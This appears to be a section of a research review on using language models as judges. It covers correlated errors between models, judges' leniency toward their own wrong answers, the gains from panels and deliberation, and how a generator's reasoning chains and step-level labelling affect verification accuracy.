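Goel's models date from 2024 and earlier, but newer models also tend to be wrong on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier judges from different providers. They were right on 91% to 93% of items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges were each 92% accurate and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items. A correlation of 0.56 raises this to about 4.8%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Across a larger set of ten judges, the average correlation was only 0.21, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The higher correlation among the three frontier judges fits the finding that more accurate models have more similar errors, although three models can't establish a trend.

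*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than expected from how often each model picks each option. The excess was significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7, which missed only 12 of the questions that GPT-4.1 missed. The models also repeated the shared wrong answers when asked again, so asking a judge several times would not have exposed them.

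Models also make similar errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. On the main data set, the errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Across all four data sets, the correlation between different models ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models of the same family than between other models.

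Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions. Part of any such correlation is also unavoidable, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

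Unlike these studies, which compare final answers, Tieman and Markou compared the text of the responses. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and compressed pairs of responses separately and together. Texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together, so comparing the compressed sizes gives a distance between the models. To remove the effect of using similar characters, they repeated the calculation with each text's bytes shuffled and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled text didn't predict.

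Models whose text differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on the ten benchmarks, even among pairs of equal ability and similar meaning. The partial rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on every benchmark, though the uncertainty interval excluded zero on only four. The corrected rate of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning, the more obvious measure, had almost no relation to this rate, which was 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes of that similarity.

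A correlation of −0.22 is too weak to use for choosing a judge for a particular generator. The result also depends on the shuffling step, because without it, models whose text differed more shared slightly more errors. The study didn't test judges, so it can't show whether a judge accepts more wrong answers from models whose writing resembles its own.

### Why mistakes converge

Some apparent shared mistakes come from faulty answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If a whole test had that share of wrong keys, and two models each solved 90% of the questions with unrelated errors, both would be marked wrong for the same correct answer on about 13% of questions, while both would actually be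 wrong on only 1%. Most benchmarks presumably have fewer faulty keys.

Other shared mistakes come from a common convention or assumption. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined questions on which four models from different families all gave the same answer but the answer key had a different one. This happened on 6 of 198 GPQA problems, all in chemistry and physics, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case, all four models gave an energy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the key had the same quantity per gram. In another, all four set up a count of revolutions in the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. Arithmetic slips would have given the models different wrong numbers. The first case is arguably a fault of the question, but a judge that makes the same assumptions as the models would approve mistakes like the second.

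Training could spread such habits between models. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with ability among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, than among the base models they started from. They suggest that developers use similar instruction data. They also tested the effect of architecture by comparing Falcon3 Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer design behind most language models, with transformers of similar size and accuracy. The table gives the CAPA of each pair.

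| Pair of models | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Instruction tuning raised similarity in every pair, and at least quadrupled it in pairs from different developers. Some of the increase may come from higher confidence, since CAPA rises with confidence and Goel and colleagues found overconfidence in the instruction-tuned models but not in the base models.

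The researchers conclude that a different architecture may not be enough to make models differ, since the two Falcon models, one a Mamba and the other a transformer, remained fairly similar. But the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was, in both the base and tuned versions. That suggests architecture matters, though the comparison covers only one Mamba model in two versions, all the similarity values are low, and the two Falcon models may differ in other ways.

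Models may also converge because they learn the same things about the world. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that one model's internal representations of text can be translated into another's, and that different networks process text similarly at similar depths. This convergence would affect models from any developer, even if they were trained on separate data.

Shared training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) are plausible direct explanations for shared mistakes, but they are hard to test from outside. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that agreement looks the same whether models reasoned independently, saw the same leaked test questions or inherited habits from a common training process. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from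 different developers, favoured each other's image captions when acting as judges. The researchers couldn't determine why because the developers of proprietary models don't disclose their training data or designs.

Developers could test these explanations by training otherwise identical models on separate data, or with and without another model's outputs, and comparing their errors. Showing that similarity causes a judge's bias is harder because it requires making a model less like the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

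## The same model, a related model, an unrelated model or a panel as judge

The judge of a model's answers can be the model itself, another model of the same family, a model of a different family, or several models at once. Lu and colleagues compared the first three kinds of judge, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models. The other 21, which their developers had trained further, came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

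The nine tasks were logic puzzles (3SAT), Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, everyday reasoning, graduate-level science, and university questions in the sciences and social sciences. Each judge reasoned step by step and then accepted or rejected an answer without seeing the correct one. Lu and colleagues averaged each judge's results separately for its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

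They compared the pairings by judge gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. To check whether judge gain predicts actual improvement, they paired 12 of the models in all 144 combinations of generator and judge. The generator kept answering until the judge accepted an answer or it had made ten attempts. The measured improvement followed the predicted gain more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

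### Stronger models as judges of themselves and of others

Models that solved the tasks more accurately were also more accurate judges, whoever had written the answers. But stronger models accepted a larger share of their own and related models' wrong answers than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Judge gain was smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged other families. Stronger models gained more than weak ones when judging other families, but not when judging themselves. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

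Part of this pattern would appear even if judges treated every model's answers the same way, because a judge with fixed acceptance rates gains less on a strong generator than on one that is right about half the time. When a strong model judges its own answers, they all come from one strong generator, while its average over other families covers 14 to 17 generators of all sizes.

Acceptance rates on wrong answers avoid this problem, but they also depend on the generator's ability. A strong model judging itself is checking a strong model's errors, which are harder for any judge to catch. Lu and colleagues' averages can't separate this effect from a model's bias toward its own answers. But the gap between related and truly unrelated judges may be wider than the averages suggest, because they count Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models as different families although both descend from the same developer's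 models.

### How similarity affects acceptance

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. An embedding model turns each solution into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two models' solutions to the same problem, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| · |**b**|),

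which the researchers averaged over all problems. They did this for the three smallest models of each of the four families, giving 24 pairs within families and 108 across them.

Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across model families. Across families, judge gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

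The researchers also measured similarity by the probability that the judge would have written the generator's text. This measure gave similar results once they had corrected for some texts being easier to predict than others. Judges again accepted wrong answers more often as similarity rose, and judge gain fell across families but not within them.

These correlations between pairs of models don't control for the generator's ability. Two strong models may write similar solutions, and the judge may miss errors because they are subtle rather than because the models are similar. Tieman and Markou, who did control for ability, found that similarity in meaning had almost no relation to how often two models gave the same wrong answer. It is sensible to choose a judge that works differently from the generator, but the cosine similarity of their solutions is weak evidence of whether it does.

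### Models that have already checked their answers

Training in reasoning widened the gap between how well models judged other models' answers and how well they judged their own. Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with the versions that Alibaba had trained further. That training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, and made the models much better at judging answers from other model families. But the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did, and gained less from judging their own answers.

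The researchers suggest that reasoning models have little to gain from judging their own answers because they already check them while solving the problem. To measure how often models do this, they searched the solutions for 17 phrases such as "wait", "let me verify" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

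An earlier check would matter because it removes the mistakes the model is able to notice. Suppose a model's first attempts contain 40 mistakes per 100 answers, of which it would notice 25 on rereading and never notice the other 15. If it answers without rereading, it can catch those 25 (62.5%) when it later judges its answers. If it rereads while solving, it corrects the 25 before judging and then catches none of the remaining 15, although its ability to spot mistakes hasn't changed. A judge that misses different mistakes could still catch some of them.

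The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek also differ from the older families in accuracy, which by itself lowers the possible gain. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from rechecking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether judging its own answers becomes useful again.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

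Judges did best, relative to how well models solved the problems, on 3SAT, Sudoku and the two sets of mathematics problems. They also gained more on these tasks, whether they judged their own answers or another model's.

In a 3SAT problem, the solver must find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause, such as "a or not b or c". This may mean trying many combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with each added variable. Checking a proposed solution only means reading through the clauses. A judge can likewise check a finished Sudoku grid row by row. Both puzzles can have several valid solutions, so a judge that only compared an answer with its own would often reject a correct answer.

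Lu and colleagues' puzzles were small, however. The 3SAT problems had two to eight variables, which allows at most 256 variable assignments, and the Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells. The advantage in checking probably came more from having a list of simple conditions to test than from the much greater effort that solving takes in theory.

To check a matrix multiplication, a judge has to do roughly the same calculation as the generator, and a judge can't confirm a fact it doesn't know. Accordingly, gains were smaller on the knowledge tasks and everyday reasoning. When models judged other models, gains were larger on tasks that models solved more often, but there was no such relation when they judged themselves.

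### Six judges and the same wrong answers

A fairer way to test whether models are lenient toward their own errors is to give every judge the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about images. The questions came from five medical datasets and asked, for example, where an abnormality was or what disease an image showed. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average, and about half of all their verdicts were mistaken.

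For the main experiment, Jin and colleagues collected all 20,394 wrong answers that the six models had given. Each model judged all of them with the same prompt and in a fresh context, without being told who had written an answer, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. Since every answer was wrong, every acceptance was an error. A language model had marked the answers against the datasets' keys, and a human expert who didn't see its labels agreed with them on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

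Some judges are lenient with everyone, and some generators make errors that fool everyone. To separate these effects from a judge's treatment of its own errors, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model that estimates several influences on a yes-or-no outcome at once. In simplified form,

log-odds of acceptance = judge + generator + dataset + own(judge) + random effects.

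The judge term measures how lenient each judge is in general, and the generator term measures how readily all judges accept that model's errors. The generator term accounts for the subtler mistakes of a stronger generator, which Lu and colleagues' averages do not separate out. The random effects allow for differences between individual questions and inputs, and for questions that are unusually hard for a particular judge. The "own" term applies only when a model judges its own answer. Its exponential is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of accepting a wrong answer are multiplied when the judge wrote it.

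| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |

All six judges were more lenient with their own errors. If a judge had a 60% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer to a question, an odds ratio of 2.32 would raise that to 78% for its own wrong answer, and a ratio of 8.53 would raise it to 93%.

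A judge can accept its own errors without recognising its own writing. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the same model solve the question again. The new answer repeated the error, or was compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, solving the question again gave the correct answer only 8.3% of the time. So a judge that compares an answer with its own solution will accept most of its own errors because it makes them again.

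The same mechanism should also make a judge more willing to accept its own correct answers. On a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, judges accepted their own correct answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers, on average. For wrong answers, the difference was 17.6 points. The preference was therefore 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), but most of it applied to correct answers too. The extra leniency toward a judge's own wrong answers was 26 points for Gemma-4, close to zero for Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, and negative for Phi-4.

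When a model uses its own verdicts to revise its answers, this leniency preserves its mistakes. Jin and colleagues had the models answer, judge and revise over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the judge, and the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

The researchers improved the judging with a method they call MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout. After the model accepts an answer, it solves the question again without seeing that answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish them. In a fresh context, it answers that question from the image without seeing either answer. Finally, it decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which one it had accepted.

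On average, this raised balanced accuracy from about 55.5% with a plain verdict to 61.2%. The model accepted fewer wrong answers (about 40%, down from 73%) but also fewer correct ones (about 62%, down from 84%). In the five-round experiment, accuracy stayed at its starting level instead of declining. The model could therefore judge its own answers better when it had something specific to check, but it still judged them poorly.

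These numbers come from small models and may not carry over to other settings. In a comparison by Jin and colleagues, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical images than on general ones.

### When a preference for one's own answers is justified

Several earlier studies found that judges prefer their own answers to those of other models, and that larger models have a stronger preference. This could be a bias, but capable models may also prefer their own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven open judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare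 a tie.

The better a judge was at solving the questions, the more often it chose its own answer, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 in the three subjects. More capable models were also better at identifying the correct answer when only one of the two was correct. In such pairs, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Strong models' preference for their own answers was therefore mostly justified.

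But when Qwen2.5-72B's own mathematics answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because such cases are rare. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, and the judge's own answer is the correct one in 96. If it prefers its own answer in 95% of those 96 pairs and in 86% of the other four, it chooses its own answer about 95 times and is wrong in only three or four of those choices. The preference causes few errors when the opponents are weaker, but a judge whose opponent is stronger has the wrong answer much more often.

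Even the 86% figure doesn't prove that the model favours its own answers as such. It covers only questions that the model couldn't solve, where it is a poor judge of anyone's answer. A judge that tossed a coin would choose its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a better answer from a reference model, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost. The excess preference is then

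excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer),

with both answers facing the same reference answer. Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the experiments of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons in all. Some of their results, with the number of questions behind each, are below.

| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over the control | Questions |
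|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

On average across the experiments, only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The other 90% matched the rate at which judges picked inferior answers regardless of who wrote them. The excess was not statistically significant in about half of the experiments. It remained large for some of the biggest models, but was often measured on few questions, such as the 20 behind the first row of the table. Roytburg and colleagues' 54.1% differs from the original study's 86% partly because they averaged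 the judge's probabilities instead of counting its final verdicts.

In Jin and colleagues' results, every judge favours its own errors, but the average excess of 17.6 points is close to the 19 to 23 points in the first three rows of the table. Both experiments control for question difficulty and still find an effect for some models. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results, though with more uncertainty, when they limited the control to answers with the same mistake as the judge's. If the excess does persist when the wrong answers are identical, repeating the same mistake isn't the whole cause, and wording or method may also contribute.

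The two studies of self-preference reached different results on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces it. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step, and least often when they were reasoning models trained on R1's outputs. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent reduction from step-by-step reasoning, and the Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more. A likely reason is that reasoning makes judges better at rejecting any wrong answer, which lowers the uncontrolled figure even if self-preference stays the same.

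### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Instead of choosing one judge, a user can average the scores of several. How much this helps depends on how often the judges err together. Suppose each of *n* judges gives a score whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With *m* judges whose errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges,

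m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five judges with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more such judges raises this number toward a limit of 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
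| 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reported a correlation of 0.21 for ten judges and 0.56 for three frontier judges from different providers. At those correlations, the more varied panel of ten is equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges are equivalent to 1.4. In the study of rough numerical estimates, two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.91, so asking one model repeatedly would add almost nothing.

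Correlated errors weaken majority votes in the same way. Suppose three judges are each wrong 8% of the time, roughly the rate of the three frontier judges. If their errors were unrelated, the majority would be wrong 1.8% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the majority would be wrong about 7.2% of the time, assuming a standard model (the beta-binomial) in which some questions are more likely than others to mislead every judge. Adding two more judges hardly reduces the error.

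The formula assumes that the judges are equally good, and it measures only scatter around their average. If all the judges overrate the same kind of answer, averaging their scores doesn't correct the error. A weaker judge can also make a panel worse than its best member, even if the judges' errors are unrelated.

### Pooling what several judges find

Judges on a panel can share their findings as well as their votes. In *Reasoning Jury*, a team at Amazon had panels look for faulty steps in long written solutions. Each judge reads the problem and solution on its own and lists the faults it finds, giving the step, an explanation, a severity and a quotation as evidence for each. The panel then reaches a common verdict through consolidation or deliberation.

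In consolidation, one model reads the solution and all the jurors' lists, checks the claims, merges them and fills gaps. In deliberation, a moderator that sees neither the problem nor the solution chooses which juror speaks next and what that juror should address. Jurors reread the solution, then defend, dispute or withdraw claims. Every juror must speak in each round, and the discussion ends when a round brings no new argument, when all agree or when the jurors start repeating themselves. The verdict includes a fault if a majority endorses it, or if one juror raises it and nobody objects.

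The main test was the Hard2Verify benchmark, which has 200 solutions to difficult competition problems. Human annotators marked the wrong steps, on average about four of the nine in each solution. Because people made the labels, jurors that share a mistake can't raise their score by agreeing on it. The table gives balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps the judges flag and the share of sound steps they don't flag. The panels' scores have 95% margins of error of about 3 points.

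| Panel | Best member alone | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Three of the four panels of open models scored higher than each of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judging alone. The fourth, made up of three Qwen copies, beat Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored just below Opus 4.6's 73.7. No panel of open models beat GPT-5.4, and adding four weaker jurors to GPT-5.4 made almost no difference. The panel of three gpt-oss-120b copies used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 but cost $12.35 for the 200 solutions, compared with $79.13 for Opus 4.6. With consolidation instead of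 deliberation, the panel cost $6.50 and scored 80.3.

The gain from three copies of one model need not contradict the effective-number formula, because the formula applies to averaging. Finding faults in a long solution is more like a search, in which several readers notice different things. Suppose three jurors each find 60% of the faulty steps and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, independently of each other. A majority vote would find 65% of the faulty steps. A list of every step that any juror flagged would include 94% of the faulty steps and 14% of the sound ones. Balanced F1 would be 74 for one juror, 78 for the majority vote and 89 for the full list.

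In the experiments, majority voting found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps and scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation, because jurors rarely flagged exactly the same steps. Combining all the reported faults did about as well as deliberation, which scored higher for four of the six panels and lower for two. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several independent readings, and the discussion mainly sorted and merged them. The gain didn't require a panel of different models. The strength of the individual model mattered more, as three copies of gpt-oss scored ten points higher than three copies of Qwen.

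Deliberation helped less on DeltaBench, a bigger set of solutions with human-labelled errors in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 after deliberation, 5.8 points above the best single copy, compared with a gain of 13 points on Hard2Verify. Opus 4.6 alone scored 58.4. Scores were much lower than on Hard2Verify.

In another experiment, a panel of four open models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) checked 1,920 solutions by Nemotron-3-Super to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Nemotron-3-Super's final answers were right 80% of the time. The panel reported at least one fault in 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with a correct one. If a user accepted only the solutions without a reported fault, the detection rate would be 96.9%, the acceptance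 rate on correct answers 67.1% and the judge gain 18.8 points.

Some of the 505 rejected solutions may contain a real flaw that didn't affect the answer, so the panel isn't necessarily too strict. The detection rate is far above the rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for strong generators, but the jurors here are much newer models and may well be able to solve most of these problems themselves. The experiment doesn't cover a generator stronger than every juror, whose mistakes all four might miss.

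## Checking long chains of reasoning

A written solution, like those the jurors read in *Reasoning Jury*, gives a judge something to check, but it can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer.

### Whether the generator's reasoning helps the judge

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten judges assess the same final answers with and without the generator's reasoning. They used 500 questions from each of two factual and two mathematical test sets. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, and wrote no reasoning of their own.

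On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the small Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. When it judged those answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% with it. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 55.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 35.4% with it, and its agreement with the answer key rose from 63.4% to 76.2%.

Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the questions correctly, had a very different effect. Tu and colleagues report each kind of mistake as a share of all answers. The table converts their figures into the acceptance rate on correct answers and the detection rate, first without the reasoning and then with it.

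| Judge | Qwen3-8B's correct answers accepted | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers rejected | DeepSeek-V3.1's correct answers accepted | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 14% | 74% → 98% | 77% → 9% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 70% → 71% | 94% → 97% | 83% → 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 55% → 77% | 78% → 98% | 82% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 71% → 92% | 92% → 78% | 88% → 37% |

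All four judges caught far fewer of DeepSeek-V3.1's errors once they could read its reasoning. When they saw only the answers, every judge rejected more of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's, so the answers weren't harder to judge. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it leads to a wrong answer.

Some answers marked wrong may be defensible. One question asks when Toyota first came to the United States, and the answer key lists 1957. Qwen3-8B answered 1958, the year it gave for the first sale, and added that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. But such cases can't explain a 70-point fall in GPT-4o's detection rate unless they make up most of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers marked wrong.

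A model's reasoning about a factual question often contains no evidence beyond its own recall. When Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is, it first placed the song on the wrong album and then gave an internally consistent explanation for naming the wrong person. A judge that doesn't know the answer can check little of that explanation.

Seeing the reasoning has had mixed effects on how well judges check mathematical answers, even though mathematical reasoning should be easier to check. On 140 answers to competition problems, half of them correct, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 52.9% to 63.6%. On easier school problems, it raised Qwen3-8B's raw accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%. Zhu and colleagues found a large benefit from explanations on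 competition mathematics, though part of it came from how they chose their items.

Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning to see what influenced the judges. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in an adult, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning about factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered 44.8% of the questions correctly. With the statements at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers, down from 48.6% without them. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0%, down from 24.4%, so it rejected nearly every correct answer. Putting the statements at the end had a smaller effect on most judges, and GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of the answers.

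Replacing the irrelevant true statements with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more false statements didn't lower it steadily. Neither kind of statement affected whether the answers were correct, so the judges were responding partly to how the reasoning read. A strong judge may still have a reason to distrust a solution that opens with irrelevant facts.

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might resist fluent text better than these judges did, but such text could still mislead it. Zhou and colleagues' judges explained their thinking first and still missed most of the strongest generators' errors.

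### Checking each step

In step-level checking, a judge labels each step of a solution right or wrong, or names the first wrong step. This is useful for proofs and for training, where a developer can reward each sound step. It also makes solutions easier to repair. *Reasoning Jury* includes a prompt that lists the flagged steps for the generator, which then solves the problem again, using the list to decide which parts of its earlier attempt to distrust.

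Judges can check long chains of reasoning well when the material is easy. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a judge found the first wrong step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, and reported no error in 97 of 100 sound ones. The solutions came from ProcessBench, an older benchmark for finding the first error.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test, *Hard2Verify*, which *Reasoning Jury* later used for its panels. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 mostly open-ended problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier mistake, and marked 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet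 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges, reporting balanced accuracy and balanced F1 for each. The two scores reveal the underlying rates. If *m* is balanced accuracy and *h* is balanced F1, the acceptance rate on correct steps and the detection rate add up to 2*m* and multiply to *hm*, so they are

m ± √(m·(m − h)).

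The table gives the results on the assumption that the higher rate is the acceptance rate, since most of these judges are too lenient. It also shows how well each judge identified the first wrong step when asked for it directly.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Finding the first wrong step (balanced F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52.5 |
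| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 2.5 |

Weak judges failed by approving nearly everything. The judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard mathematics problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge needs some minimum solving ability to check at all. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, so success on easier problems is little evidence of how well a judge will check olympiad proofs.

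The strict labelling rule makes it easier to label all the steps correctly than to find the first error. Once a judge has found that error, it can mark the steps that depend on it as wrong without examining them closely. Even GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on finding the first error than on labelling all the steps.

The judge's instructions also affect how well it finds errors, and the better method depends on the judge. When GPT-5 labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it had marked wrong, its score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker judge, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

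Longer reasoning helped more than repeated attempts. Raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on step labels from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts barely improved on a single attempt.

### When checking is easier than solving

For each problem, Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each of the three generators got right as a solver with the share it labelled correctly when it judged its own solution. The second share was higher on all but a few problems. The researchers conclude that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the generator to identify errors reliably.

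This comparison sets a low bar for the judge. A judge that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the solver, so to do better it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama-3.3-70B does so on the whole benchmark, even though it misses nine out of ten errors. By the rates in the table, it catches about 79 of the 780 wrong steps and wrongly flags about 17 of the 1,080 correct ones, which puts its raw accuracy at 61% against a solving rate of 58%.

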